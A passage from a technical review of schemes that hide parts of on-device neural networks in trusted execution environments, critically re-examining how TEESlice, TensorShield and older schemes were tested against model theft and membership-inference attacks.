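where *c*in is the number of input channels, *c*out the number of filters, *k* the width of a filter, and *h* × *w* the size of the output grid. Zhang and colleagues count operations because running times depend on the TEE, and TEEs differ widely. As a check, they timed three of the schemes on Intel SGX, and the running time rose whenever the share did.

The measure ignores traffic between the TEE and the rest of the machine, which can matter more than the arithmetic. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies language models whose developers put only the privately trained add-on weights in the TEE, and attributes the slowness of that design to communication with the TEE.

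Four of the five schemes have a setting that controls how much of the network is hidden. For DarkneTZ, the researchers hid more and more layers starting from the output, and for Serdab starting from the input. For Magnitude, they raised the share of hidden weights from 1%, and for SOTER the share of hidden layers from 10%. ShadowNet has no such setting, so they left it out.

They never state the tolerance Δ, but their results allow an estimate. Hiding only the last layer of VGG16 passed on CIFAR-10, where a gradient-based membership attack reached 52.52% accuracy, but failed on UTKFace, where the confidence-based attack reached 52.79%. If the same tolerance applied to both, it was between 2.5 and 2.8 points, measured from 50% accuracy. For theft, the tolerance was below 2.3 points, because Magnitude's 1% setting failed for ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, where the stolen copy was 14.31% accurate, compared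 with 12.07% under full shielding.

These limits are tight for results reported without any spread over repeated runs. In the re-test, the accuracies of unshielded victims and their copies differed by as much as 3.8 points. A safe setting could therefore fail, or an unsafe one pass, by chance alone.

### The cost of stopping each attack

The table gives the share of operations that had to move into the TEE, averaged over the twelve combinations of AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 with the four datasets. Zhang and colleagues publish the averages for substitute accuracy and the confidence-based membership attack. The others are plain averages of the results in their appendix.

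| Measure of the attacker's success | Deep layers (DarkneTZ) | Shallow layers (Serdab) | Large weights (Magnitude) | Intermediate layers (SOTER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute accuracy | 82% | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| Fidelity | 82% | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| Transfer rate | 95% | 98% | 93% | 99% |
| Membership inference from confidence | 17% | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| Membership inference from gradients | 15% | 67% | 65% | 38% |
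| Generalisation gap | 76% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Confidence gap | 92% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

To stop theft, a developer has to shield nearly the whole network. The averages make the schemes look better than they usually are, because in 35 of the 48 combinations of scheme, network and dataset, only shielding the whole network was safe. Seven of the 13 exceptions are on UTKFace, where the attacker labels nearly half of the faces correctly even under full shielding.

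Shielding 82% of the operations saves little time. If the TEE is 30 times slower than the GPU, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the network takes about 25 times as long as on the GPU alone, compared with 30 times under full shielding. Their own method, TEESlice, needed to shield about 5% of the operations.

Li and colleagues repeated the search with ResNet34 and VGG19 added, for a total of twenty cases. To stop theft, the average share of operations that had to be shielded was 83% for deep layers, 94% for shallow layers, 82% for large weights and 97% for intermediate layers. The drop for large weights, from 91% to 82%, comes almost entirely from two ResNet34 cases that passed with 5% and 20% of the operations shielded. In those cases, the attacker's training seems to have failed at Magnitude's usual setting, and a search of this kind counts a failed attack as evidence that little shielding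 is enough. Had both cases needed full shielding, the average would have stayed at 91%.

Membership inference looks much easier to stop, at least for the attacks in the fourth and fifth rows. Hiding the last 17% of the operations was enough on average, which fits the view in DarkneTZ that the end of a network holds the most traces of individual training images. But removing the generalisation gap requires hiding 76% of the operations, and while the gap remains, an attacker can still beat guessing by answering "in" for every image the network labels correctly.

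The two measures differ most for SOTER with VGG16 on CIFAR-100, where the re-test's attack had missed a leak. Shielding 0.1% of the operations reduced the confidence-based attack to the level of guessing, but removing the generalisation gap required shielding the whole network.

### AlexNet on four datasets

A setting that is safe for one dataset can fail on another, even with the same network. The AlexNet in these tests has five convolutional layers, so hiding layers starting at the output end gives five main settings.

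| Convolutional layers hidden | Share of operations | What newly falls to the full-shielding level |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 15.78% | Membership inference from confidence and from gradients, on all four datasets |
| Last two | 39.44% | Theft on STL10 and UTKFace; generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and STL10 |
| Last three | 57.19% | Confidence gap on CIFAR-10 |
| Last four | 90.06% | Transfer of adversarial examples on UTKFace; generalisation and confidence gaps on CIFAR-100 |
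| All five | 100% | Theft on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100; transfer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10; generalisation gap on UTKFace; confidence gap on STL10 and UTKFace |

Hiding two layers is enough to prevent theft on STL10, but it doesn't protect against adversarial examples on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, theft succeeds until the whole network is in the TEE.

With only the final layer hidden, as DarkneTZ recommends, the attacker's copy reached 77.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.17% on STL10. From those two figures, a developer would wrongly expect the datasets to need about the same protection.

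Part of the difference may come from the attacker's query budget, which is at most 1% of the size of the victim's training set. STL10 is much smaller than CIFAR-10, so the attacker has fewer labels to learn the hidden layers from. The theft attack on AlexNet also did badly on STL10 against SOTER and ShadowNet. With more labels, the two-layer setting might fail on STL10 too.

The CIFAR-10 result is odd in the other direction. With four layers hidden, the attacker can read only the first. The operation shares in the table match a common small-image version of AlexNet, whose first layer holds about 1% of the weights. Fine-tuning tends to change early layers little, so the attacker could have taken nearly the same weights from the public model. This layer seems unlikely to help the attacker much, and an ordinary difference between training runs may have been counted as a failure because the tolerance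 was so narrow.

### TensorShield's critical tensors

*TensorShield* (2025) reports that hiding a few well-chosen tensors, each the block of weights for a single layer, gives almost as much protection as full shielding. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, hiding about 8% of the weights was enough. In Zhang and colleagues' search, the same network and dataset required shielding 95% of the operations under the scheme that hides large weights, and 100% under the other three schemes.

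The attacker is nearly the same as in the re-test, with the same public model, label-only answers and 1% query budget, and also knows how the defence works. TensorShield's evaluation used the same published code for theft and membership inference as Zhang and colleagues.

The designers choose the tensors in three steps.

1. They score each tensor by multiplying two quantities. The first is how much the tensor's latest training updates reduced the loss, averaged over its weights so that large tensors don't win by size alone. The second is 1 − cos(*A*victim, *A*public), where each *A* is a heat map of the parts of an image that the layer responds to, one for the victim and one for the public model. If the two maps are alike, the score is close to zero, because the attacker could get the same ability from the public model.

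2. They hide the highest-scoring tensors and simulate the theft. They add tensors until the attacker's accuracy is at most one point above the full-shielding result.

3. They then try to hide less of each chosen tensor, as long as the protection holds.

Running every simulated attack to the end would take too long, so the method measures how fast the attacker's loss falls at the start. In an example using VGG16 on CIFAR-10, hiding the top three or five tensors gave the attacker a much lower starting loss than full shielding did. With nine hidden, the attacker's loss curve closely matched the one under full shielding. Each test took about 11 passes through the data on average, instead of 100.

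Nine tensors are a large part of VGG16, which has only 13 convolutional layers. Not all of them have to stay in the TEE, because TensorShield obfuscates critical tensors and runs them on the GPU when the GPU is faster.

The designers tested ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and Tiny ImageNet. On average, the attacker's copies were 1.03 times as accurate as under full shielding, and membership inference was 1.00 times as accurate. On a phone-class board, predictions were on average 4.32 times as fast as with the whole network in the TEE. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, one prediction took 0.124 seconds instead of 0.299 seconds.

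### Whether the two results conflict

TensorShield's 8% is a share of the weights, while Zhang and colleagues' 95% is a share of the operations. A convolutional layer uses each weight once for every position in its output grid, and the grids are largest near the input. In the small-image ResNet18 that fits Zhang and colleagues' figures, the first half of the operations uses about 6% of the weights. The last two of the network's eight blocks hold three-quarters of the weights but do 24% of the operations. So 8% of the weights could account for between about 3% and more than half of the operations, depending on which tensors are hidden.

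The two searches also covered different choices of what to hide. Zhang and colleagues tried hiding layers from one end, random layers, or the largest weights, so their result doesn't rule out a small safe set scattered through the network. TensorShield looks for such a set. In one of its comparisons on ResNet18, the attack still worked when four deep layers with more than 85% of the weights were hidden. In both papers, the safe setting differs between datasets, so TensorShield repeats the selection for every model.

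The results are therefore compatible on paper. But it is unclear how much TensorShield's test proves, because its designers used the same kind of attack to choose the tensors and to grade the choice. They kept adding tensors until that attack's accuracy was within one percentage point of its accuracy under full shielding, then reported that the two were close. When the attacker is 20% to 50% accurate under full shielding, one extra point gives a ratio of 1.02 to 1.05, so an average of 1.03 is about what the selection rule allows. A fair test needs an attack that the designers did not tune against.

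One such attack would use the data passing in and out of the TEE. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield runs the critical tensors inside the TEE but does not mask the activations that cross its boundary. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees both the input and the output of a hidden convolution can recover its weights by solving linear equations. TensorShield identifies one tensor in ResNet18's third stage as especially specific to the victim. Each of its filters has 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights, plus an offset. In the usual version of the network for 32 × 32 images, the output grid is 8 × 8, so each image gives the attacker 64 equations per filter. If the inputs vary enough, the same 19 images would suffice to recover all 256 filters.

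If the TEE also applies the ReLU that follows, the attacker can use only the positions where the output is positive, so he would need perhaps twice as many images, still far below his limit of 500 queries. The attack gets harder where several shielded layers follow one another, since he can't see the values between them. TensorShield does not test this attack.

They also measured only the accuracy of the substitute and of membership inference. They warn in their introduction that a thief could use a copy to mislead a self-driving car's vision, but they report neither fidelity nor transfer rates. Even a poor copy can produce adversarial examples that fool the victim, as happened with SOTER's AlexNet on UTKFace, and the same could be true for an attacker who holds 92% of a victim's weights. The membership result is similarly incomplete because they did not report the copies' generalisation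 gap.

No one appears to have published an independent re-test of TensorShield. *MirageNet* re-tested four earlier schemes with its own theft attacks and query budgets. Copies stolen from an unprotected model were 2.60 times as accurate as copies made under full shielding. The ratio was 2.44 for Magnitude, 2.25 for SOTER, 1.95 for ShadowNet and 1.14 for GroupCover, which obfuscates all the linear layers.

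The closest thing to a challenge is an attack in *DistShield* (Song, Xiong and Sun, 2026) on models whose critical parameters are obfuscated, with only the keys kept in the TEE. *DistShield* found that the obfuscated parameters form unusual clusters that reveal which ones are protected, and that an attacker can use this to recover over 97% of the model's parameters. TensorShield uses the same method when it sends critical tensors to the GPU, as it does for the larger images of STL10 and Tiny ImageNet. Whether its obfuscation leaves such clusters is untested.

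## TEESlice: testing a defence against stronger attackers

The five older schemes leak because fine-tuning changes every weight before the developer decides which ones to hide. Zhang and colleagues built TEESlice to reverse that order, then tested it against the attacks from their re-test. They also varied what the attacker knows and how many labels he can collect.

### Choosing the exposed part before training

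The developer starts with a public model, called the backbone, and never changes its weights. The tests always used a ResNet18 as the backbone, whatever the original network. The developer adds small layers, called slices, that link nearby backbone layers, and trains only those on the private data. They then remove the least important slices a few at a time and retrain, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original network's. On the phone, the TEE runs the remaining slices and the backbone's non-linear layers, such as ReLU, while the GPU does the backbone's multiplications. The attacker could therefore have downloaded every exposed weight. Zhang and colleagues call this approach partition before training.

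The data passing between the TEE and the GPU depends on the private slices, so the TEE masks it with random numbers. If the masking works, an attacker who watches the GPU sees a public model processing data that looks random. The attacker then has only the labels, as under full shielding, plus whatever they can learn about the layout of the slices. The theft test on TEESlice measures how much knowing the layout helps. It can't detect a leak in the masked traffic, because the attack doesn't use that traffic.

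### Scores under the standard attack

Over the twelve main cases, attackers' copies of TEESlice models averaged 29.1% accuracy, compared with 24.3% under full shielding and 73.1% under SOTER, the best of the five older schemes. The published ratio of TEESlice to full shielding is 1.23. Membership inference scored exactly 50% in every case, largely because of how the researchers built the attacker's copy. The TEE did 4.95% of the operations on average, ranging from 0.34% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to 12.48% for AlexNet on both CIFAR datasets. With ResNet34 and VGG19 included, Li and colleagues report a ratio of 1.32 and a shielded share of 3.44%.

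On a desktop computer with Intel SGX, TEESlice classified 41 to 86 images per second, about 6 to 47 times as many as the same machine did with the whole network in the enclave. Running the slices took 40% of the time, moving data between the enclave and the GPU took 36%, and the non-linear layers took 21%. The GPU did nearly all the arithmetic but accounted for under 3% of the time.

The cases summarised by the ratio of 1.23 also differ widely. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the attacker's copy under TEESlice, then under full shielding.

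| Original network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.04% / 24.38% | 8.27% / 10.68% | 24.15% / 15.26% | 52.27% / 48.62% |
| ResNet18 | 31.40% / 19.88% | 10.90% / 15.41% | 29.19% / 21.66% | 51.95% / 45.41% |
| VGG16 | 30.87% / 14.62% | 9.78% / 10.93% | 32.92% / 18.97% | 48.37% / 45.46% |
| ResNet34 | 26.43% / 12.07% | 10.67% / 17.22% | 34.19% / 20.77% | 48.50% / 46.16% |
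| VGG19 | 24.08% / 10.90% | 11.47% / 10.54% | 36.11% / 19.93% | 47.09% / 46.44% |

The attacker did better against TEESlice than against full shielding in 15 of the 20 cases. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, his copy was more than twice as accurate. He did worse in the other five: AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and, on CIFAR-100, every network except VGG19. All the copies were far less accurate than the unshielded models. The unshielded VGG16 had an accuracy of 92.95% on CIFAR-10.

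Zhang and colleagues call these results comparable with full shielding. But when they searched for safe settings of the older schemes, they counted a copy that beat full shielding by 2.24 points as a failure. TEESlice exceeds that margin in 13 of the 20 cases. The table of safe settings still lists TEESlice's shielded share next to the others, as if it had met the same condition.

These gaps need not mean that TEESlice leaks, because the two attackers trained different networks. The attacker facing TEESlice trained a copy of the hybrid (the ResNet18 backbone with its slices), while the attacker facing full shielding trained a public version of the original network. On CIFAR-10, the copies of fully shielded VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet34 models scored between 10.90% and 14.62%, where guessing scores 10%. These networks may learn badly from fewer than 500 labels, in which case the comparison makes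 full shielding look more protective than it is.

### What the attacker knows of the architecture

The researchers repeated the theft with two other attackers. One knows only which public backbone TEESlice uses and trains a plain ResNet18. The other knows the original network's architecture and trains a copy with the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues call the second attacker unrealistic because the phone never holds the original network. The table gives simple averages over the five networks.

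| Dataset | Knows slices and backbone | Knows backbone only | Knows original network | Full shielding | No shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.4% | 24.1% | 22.1% | 16.4% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 17.2% | 12.3% | 13.0% | 72.6% |
| STL10 | 31.3% | 32.7% | 32.3% | 19.3% | 86.4% |
| UTKFace | 49.6% | 51.8% | 50.7% | 46.4% | 90.1% |
| All | 29.4% | 31.5% | 29.3% | 23.8% | 85.1% |

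The attacker who knew where the slices were did slightly worse overall than the one who knew only the backbone, and much worse on CIFAR-100. This is encouraging for TEESlice because the layout of the slices is the only exposed information shaped by training on private data. The pruning step keeps the slices that matter most for the developer's task.

It also matters because a developer can't count on keeping the architecture secret. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) interrupted an Intel SGX enclave after nearly every instruction and timed each one. They used the timings to recover the architectures of networks running inside the enclave, with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy depending on the software library. Their attacker needs control of the operating system and a copy of the library, but no physical access. Zhang and colleagues' default attacker already knows the architecture.

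The last attacker allows a fairer comparison with full shielding because he uses the same architecture and budget as the attacker there, and sees only labels. If TEESlice leaks nothing, their averages should match, but his is 5.5 points higher. The largest gap is for ResNet34 on STL10, where his copy reached 42.02%, against 20.77% under full shielding.

The labels probably don't explain this, because the two ResNet34 victims, original and hybrid, classify 88.22% and 86.15% of STL10 images correctly and so must give the same label to most images. More likely, the two sets of runs differed in some setting. The ResNet18 results also suggest this. The backbone and the original network are both a ResNet18 in those runs, so two of the attackers should be training the same thing, yet they scored 25.63% and 17.33% on CIFAR-10, and 18.33% and 7.78% on CIFAR-100. Chance alone is an unlikely cause,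 because the attacker who knew only the backbone scored within 0.3 points of 32.7% on STL10 for all five victims. Perhaps the two columns use different versions of ResNet18. These seemingly equivalent attacks differ by 8 to 10 points, which is more than the average gap between TEESlice and full shielding.

### From 50 to 30,000 labels

Zhang and colleagues also varied the query budget, which the standard attack keeps below 1% of the size of the training set. They tried 12 budgets, from 50 labels to 30,000, which is 60% of the size of the CIFAR training sets. At each budget, they attacked both TEESlice and full shielding, training copies with the hybrid architecture, the plain backbone and each of the original architectures.

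This is the best-designed comparison in the paper because the attackers on both sides train the same networks. The researchers publish the results as curves, with only two summary numbers. Copies with the backbone architecture performed 1.0076 times as well against TEESlice as against full shielding. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired measurements, gave a p-value of 0.81 for the difference in accuracy.

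A ratio this close to 1 is hard to reconcile with the tables above. At the small budget, the backbone attacker averaged 31.5% against TEESlice, compared with an average of 23.8% under full shielding. If the same attacker scores nearly the same under full shielding, most of the extra accuracy in the tables comes from a weak choice of copy in the full-shielding attack.

The language tests are much less informative. The researchers trained copies of BART, a 2019 language model, on three tasks with two possible answers each, then stole the trained copies. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

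| Setting | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shielding | 50.92% | 68.87% | 48.38% | 56.05% |
| TEESlice | 50.92% | 68.64% | 46.93% | 55.49% |
| No shielding | 92.55% | 85.05% | 66.79% | 81.46% |

The scores under TEESlice and full shielding are almost identical, but both are about what an attacker would get without stealing anything. The SST-2 validation set has 872 sentences, of which 444 are positive, so a copy that always answers "positive" scores 50.92%. In MRPC about two pairs in three are paraphrases, and in RTE about half the answers are yes. The copies had apparently learned nothing in either setting, and two attackers who both fail will always look equivalent. A useful test would raise the budget until the attacker on the fully shielded model starts to succeed, then check whether an attacker on TEESlice can succeed with a smaller budget. Zhang and colleagues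 didn't vary the budget here. They also skipped membership inference, arguing that their way of splitting the model leaks nothing more about the training data.

For their transformer version of TEESlice, Li and colleagues used LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a large model by training small add-on layers. They tried it on four image transformers and report that the add-on layers account for about 0.09% of the operations. They measured accuracy and computation but did not run any attacks.

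### What a p-value of 0.81 can show

The researchers conclude from the p-value that the accuracy of the stolen copies "has no difference" between TEESlice and full shielding, but the test does not support that conclusion.

The Wilcoxon test computes the difference between each pair of results, here from the same attack against the two settings. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If neither setting has an advantage, the two sums should be similar. The p-value of 0.81 means that, if there were no real difference, a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur 81% of the time.

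A high p-value can mean that the settings are alike, or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to tell them apart. With five pairs, for example, the test's lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the result would miss the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the attacker did better against TEESlice all five times. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many pairs they used.

The same test gives a different result on the 20 pairs in the first table. The ranks of the cases where the attacker did better against TEESlice sum to 174, and the other ranks sum to 36. The p-value is about 0.01, which would normally count as evidence that TEESlice is the weaker of the two. This is poor evidence of a leak because the attackers trained different networks, but a reader who accepts the first p-value as proof of equality should be concerned by the second.

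An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the defence. The tester starts from the assumption that the scheme does leak, and asks whether the data rule that out. He needs four things:

1. A margin, set before the experiment, for the largest gain that the developer can accept, like the Δ in Zhang and colleagues' pass mark.

2. The same choice of copies on both sides, so that each attacker can use his best one.

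3. Several runs of each case with different random starting points, to measure the noise.

4. A confidence interval for the average difference. If the whole 90% interval lies between −Δ and +Δ, the two settings are equivalent within that margin. For security, only the upper end matters, since nobody minds a scheme that makes theft harder.

Across the 20 pairs, the average difference is 5.6 points in the attacker's favour, with a 90% interval of roughly 2.7 to 8.5 points. A developer who can tolerate a difference of 10 points could therefore call TEESlice equivalent to full shielding, but one who can tolerate only 5 could not. The true uncertainty is greater, because the 20 cases share four datasets and each score comes from a single run. It also may not make sense to use the same margin for every dataset. Five points would be a small difference on UTKFace, where the fully shielded copies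 score about 46%, but more than a third of their score on CIFAR-100.

The claim that TEESlice does not reduce accuracy rests on the same reasoning, this time with a p-value of 0.75. The average loss is small, at 0.34% of the original accuracy excluding AlexNet. But on CIFAR-100, ResNet34 fell from 81.00% to 76.53% and ResNet18 from 79.94% to 76.79%, both well beyond the 1% loss that the pruning step is meant to allow.

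### The reviewers' doubts about one-time pads

All of these tests rest on the assumption that the masking works. TEESlice uses one-time pads, which are random masks of the kind that ShadowNet adds to its layers' inputs, and it uses each pad only once. Suppose a backbone weight is 3, the private value is 5, the pad is 90, and all arithmetic wraps around at the prime number 101. The GPU receives 5 + 90 = 95 and returns 3 × 95 = 285, which wraps around to 83. The TEE already has the value of 3 × 90 = 270, which wraps around to 68. It subtracts 68 from 83 and gets 15, which is 3 × 5, and the GPU has received only a random number.

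If the pads failed, the attacker would see each slice's inputs and outputs. He could then solve for the slice's weights, as an attacker could for TensorShield's unmasked tensors. Because the slices are small, he would have few unknowns to find.

Several of the conference's reviewers questioned whether one-time pads are secure and practical in this design. They worried that a heavily used device would run out of pads, and that replacing them would add overhead missing from the evaluation. They accepted the paper because earlier systems had used such pads and nobody had decisively shown them to be insecure or impractical.

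Zhang and colleagues reply that the scheme is provably secure because it never reuses a pad. To make it practical, they propose loading a small supply of pads when the app is set up and having the TEE request more from the developer when less than, say, 5% is left.

The first answer is sound as long as the pads are random and fresh. The second is less convincing, because the TEE also needs the backbone's response to each pad (the 68 in the example), and computing that takes as much arithmetic as running the layer. In the usual ResNet18 for 32 × 32 images, the responses for one prediction come to about 600,000 numbers, or more than two megabytes at four bytes each. An app that classifies a few photos a day could easily download that, but one that analyses 30 camera frames per second, the researchers' target for real-time use, would need more than 60 megabytes of new responses every second.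 The TEE could instead compute the responses while the phone is idle, but it would still do all the backbone's arithmetic, only earlier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that both options have a high overhead, which none of the published speeds includes.

To save storage, some systems keep a small fixed set of pads with their responses and mix them in new proportions for each prediction. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) studied these systems in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. The mixtures look random, but they can vary in only as many directions as there are stored pads, and an attacker who collects enough mixtures can work out those directions. Saini and colleagues used this to recover the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes, without using a public model. Their comparison includes SOTER and ShadowNet but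 not TEESlice, whose design forbids reusing pads. If a developer reused pads in TEESlice to save storage, it would probably be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

Transformers add a further difficulty, because their attention step multiplies two sets of private values together. With pads *r* and *s* on the two inputs *x* and *y*, the GPU computes

(*x* + *r*)(*y* + *s*) = *xy* + *xs* + *ry* + *rs*

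The TEE can prepare only *rs* in advance. The middle terms depend on the user's input, and computing them takes as much work as the original multiplication. Li and colleagues therefore train the model to replace some attention steps with a simpler form that pads can protect. Their 0.09% figure for shielded operations counts only the add-on layers and leaves out any ordinary attention that stays in the TEE.

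### No outside test so far

Every published score for TEESlice comes from the team that designed it. The researchers used the same standard attack against all six schemes, which makes the comparison fair, but they had no reason to look for an attack that works only on their own scheme. They did adapt the attack to ShadowNet, and the adaptation broke that scheme.

Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on TEESlice, or a re-test of it, in 2025 or 2026. In their May 2026 review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues repeat the claim that it protects a model as well as full shielding, and mention no attack on it. The ArrowMatch attack from *Game of Arrows* (2025) does not apply in its published form, because it recovers disguised private weights, and the weights TEESlice exposes are already public.

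An outside tester would have to attack the boundary between the TEE and the GPU. They could look for repeated pads, measure how the enclave behaves when its supply of pads runs out, or return false results from the GPU and watch how the enclave's next messages change. TEESlice defends against this last attack with a quick random check of the GPU's multiplications, but the researchers describe the check as periodic, so some false results could go undetected between checks. Their evaluation includes no attacker who tampers with the computation. The code for both the researchers' attacks and the prototype is public, so another team could run these tests.

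## Whether a fully shielded model is a sound zero point

TEESlice's claim to match full shielding depends on the full-shielding score as much as on TEESlice's own score, and every ratio for the five older schemes depends just as much on the full-shielding score. For the same hidden network, that score changes with how many labels the attacker collects, how well he uses them, and what the TEE returns with each answer.

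### Dividing by a small number

Zhang and colleagues rate each scheme by its ratio to full shielding, which can be large even for a modest leak if the full-shielding score is small. The same results can also show how much of the distance from full shielding to no shielding the attacker covers. With *R* for his success, as in the pass mark,

share of the gap = (*R*(*C*) − *R*(full)) / (*R*(none) − *R*(full))

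A share of 0% means the attacker gained nothing from the exposed part, and 100% means hiding the rest made no difference. The table compares the two measures for VGG16 under DarkneTZ. The accuracies come from Zhang and colleagues. The ratios and shares are new calculations from those accuracies.

| Dataset | Full shielding | DarkneTZ | No shielding | Ratio to full shielding | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
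| CIFAR-10 | 14.62% | 87.76% | 92.95% | 6.0 | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.93% | 63.68% | 72.78% | 5.8 | 85% |
| STL10 | 18.97% | 89.17% | 90.03% | 4.7 | 99% |
| UTKFace | 45.46% | 87.60% | 91.51% | 1.9 | 92% |

DarkneTZ protects the UTKFace model about three times as well as the CIFAR-100 model by the ratio, but less well by the shares. The shares are closer to what a developer needs to know. The UTKFace copy is within four points of the unshielded one, while the CIFAR-100 copy is nine points short.

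The UTKFace ratio is low because the baseline is high, and the attacker did little to reach that baseline. Roughly 10,000 of the 22,000 faces in the four groups that Zhang and colleagues use are labeled White, so a model that always answers White scores about 46%. The copies of the five fully shielded UTKFace victims scored between 45.41% and 48.62%, so those copies may have learned almost nothing.

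For membership inference, the ratio instead understates the attacker's gain. Guessing scores 50%, so the ratio can never exceed 2, and DarkneTZ's average of 1.28 looks small next to its 3.92 for theft. As a share of the gap, DarkneTZ's 1.28 becomes 71% and SOTER's 1.16 becomes 41%.

The share becomes unstable when the two baselines are close, and noise can push it past 100%, as with ShadowNet's VGG16 on CIFAR-100, where the copy scored 72.85%, compared with 72.78% with no shielding. Any error in the full-shielding score also makes the share inaccurate.

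### How many labels a phone gives away

Zhang and colleagues say that stealing a model through its answers usually takes tens of thousands of queries. Their baseline attacker had fewer than 500 labels from a CIFAR victim, a small fraction of that number.

The query limit is hard to enforce on a phone, whose owner can query the model offline. Atrey, Sinha and colleagues (2023) therefore assume no query limit in *SODA*, a study of how on-device models leak a company's business information. Without one, only the device's speed limits how fast an attacker can collect labels. Zhang and colleagues' desktop classified 7.67 images per second with a whole ResNet18 inside the SGX enclave. At that rate, 500 labels take about a minute, 5,000 take 11 minutes and 30,000 take 65 minutes. TEESlice runs faster, so an attacker could collect 30,000 labels from it in about eight minutes.

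More labels help an attacker a lot if the attack uses them well. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attack that uses diffusion models, which generate images, to steal a model. With 5,000 queries that returned only labels, its copy reached 81.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An earlier method, DisGuide, reached 12.57% with the same number of queries. Methods like DisGuide train an image generator and the copy against each other, which takes far more queries to work. A tester who used DisGuide with 5,000 queries would have concluded that full shielding leaks almost nothing.

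A skilled attacker may need fewer than 5,000 labels. Jagielski and colleagues got better results with 250, though they also had the victim's training images. Few real attackers have those images, but many could find similar ones.

If an attacker did as well as the diffusion attack against the re-test's fully shielded VGG16 on CIFAR-10, DarkneTZ's ratio would fall from 6.0 to 1.08, and its share of the gap from 93% to 54%. The true figures would be higher, because the attacker on DarkneTZ would also gain from extra labels. Much of the sixfold leak in the table would still disappear, because full shielding would no longer protect the model well.

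Other attacks try to recover the hidden weights exactly. Carlini and others (Eurocrypt 2025) showed that this is possible for simple ReLU networks using only their output labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack on networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Their copies gave the same label as the original network on over 98% of inputs.

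Those networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. With the full 784-pixel image as input, the smaller one has about 13,500 parameters to recover, against 11 million in a ResNet18. The attack learns about a unit by finding inputs at which its ReLU switches between zero and a positive value, but some units are almost always positive. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that observing such a switch becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper, and that a single almost-always-positive unit can block the attack. It proposes recovering the missing weights through deeper layers instead. For now, networks of the size that shielding papers test look safe from exact recovery.

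The low transfer rates under full shielding are not a limit on attacks either, because an attacker can make adversarial images without a copy of the model, as in the attack on the fully hidden DeiT-Base. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes another such attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that flips the victim's label.

### Why membership inference scores 50%

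Zhang and colleagues attribute the 50% for full shielding to the attacker's starting point. The attacker's copy begins as a public model, which contains no information about the victim's private training data, so they expect the attacker to do no better than guess. For the same reason, they give the copies a generalisation gap and a confidence gap of exactly 0% under both full shielding and TEESlice.

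However, the attacker then trains that copy on labels from a model that was trained on the private data. Zhang and colleagues used Li and Zhang's transfer attack, which builds on the finding that labels carry membership information. The victim model labels the attacker's own images, and the attacker trains a copy on them and computes the copy's loss on the record of interest. A low loss suggests that the record was a member of the victim's training data. The copy's losses on members and non-members differed clearly, even though neither group was in the copy's training data.

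For the most overfitted of Li and Zhang's CIFAR-10 victims, the transfer attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for guessing "in" for every correctly labelled image. But the attack needs many labels. Li and Zhang used between 5,000 and 42,000 against a CIFAR-100 victim trained on 7,000 images, and the attack worked better with more. With fewer than 500, the trace of the victim's training data may be too faint to find in the copy, so 50% may be the copy's true score. A developer can learn little from that score about what the victim reveals.

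An attacker can guess that a record was in the training set whenever the victim labels it correctly, which takes one query per record and no copy of the victim. This rule beats random guessing (50%) by half the victim's generalisation gap, so it reaches 69.2% on the re-test's ResNet18 for CIFAR-100. The table applies the rule to the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues list for their own victims and compares the results with their published attack scores, averaged over the four datasets.

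| Network | Full shielding, published | Full shielding, label rule | SOTER, published | DarkneTZ, published | No shielding, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50.0% | 64.8% | 60.2% | 58.8% | 68.4% |
| ResNet18 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.1% | 67.1% | 73.0% |
| VGG16 | 50.0% | 57.2% | 53.7% | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The label rule averages 61.0% over all twelve cases. Anyone who can query a model can use the rule, so no shield can keep a capable attacker below that score. The published scores for SOTER are below it in eight of the twelve cases, even though the attacker against SOTER could also read most of the network.

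### Reading confidence from labels

Label-only attacks improve on the simple rule by estimating the confidence that the TEE hides. Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain the idea with a classifier that has one linear layer and two classes. Its confidence that an input *x* belongs to the first class is σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The distance from *x* to the boundary where the label changes is

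|*w* · *x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖

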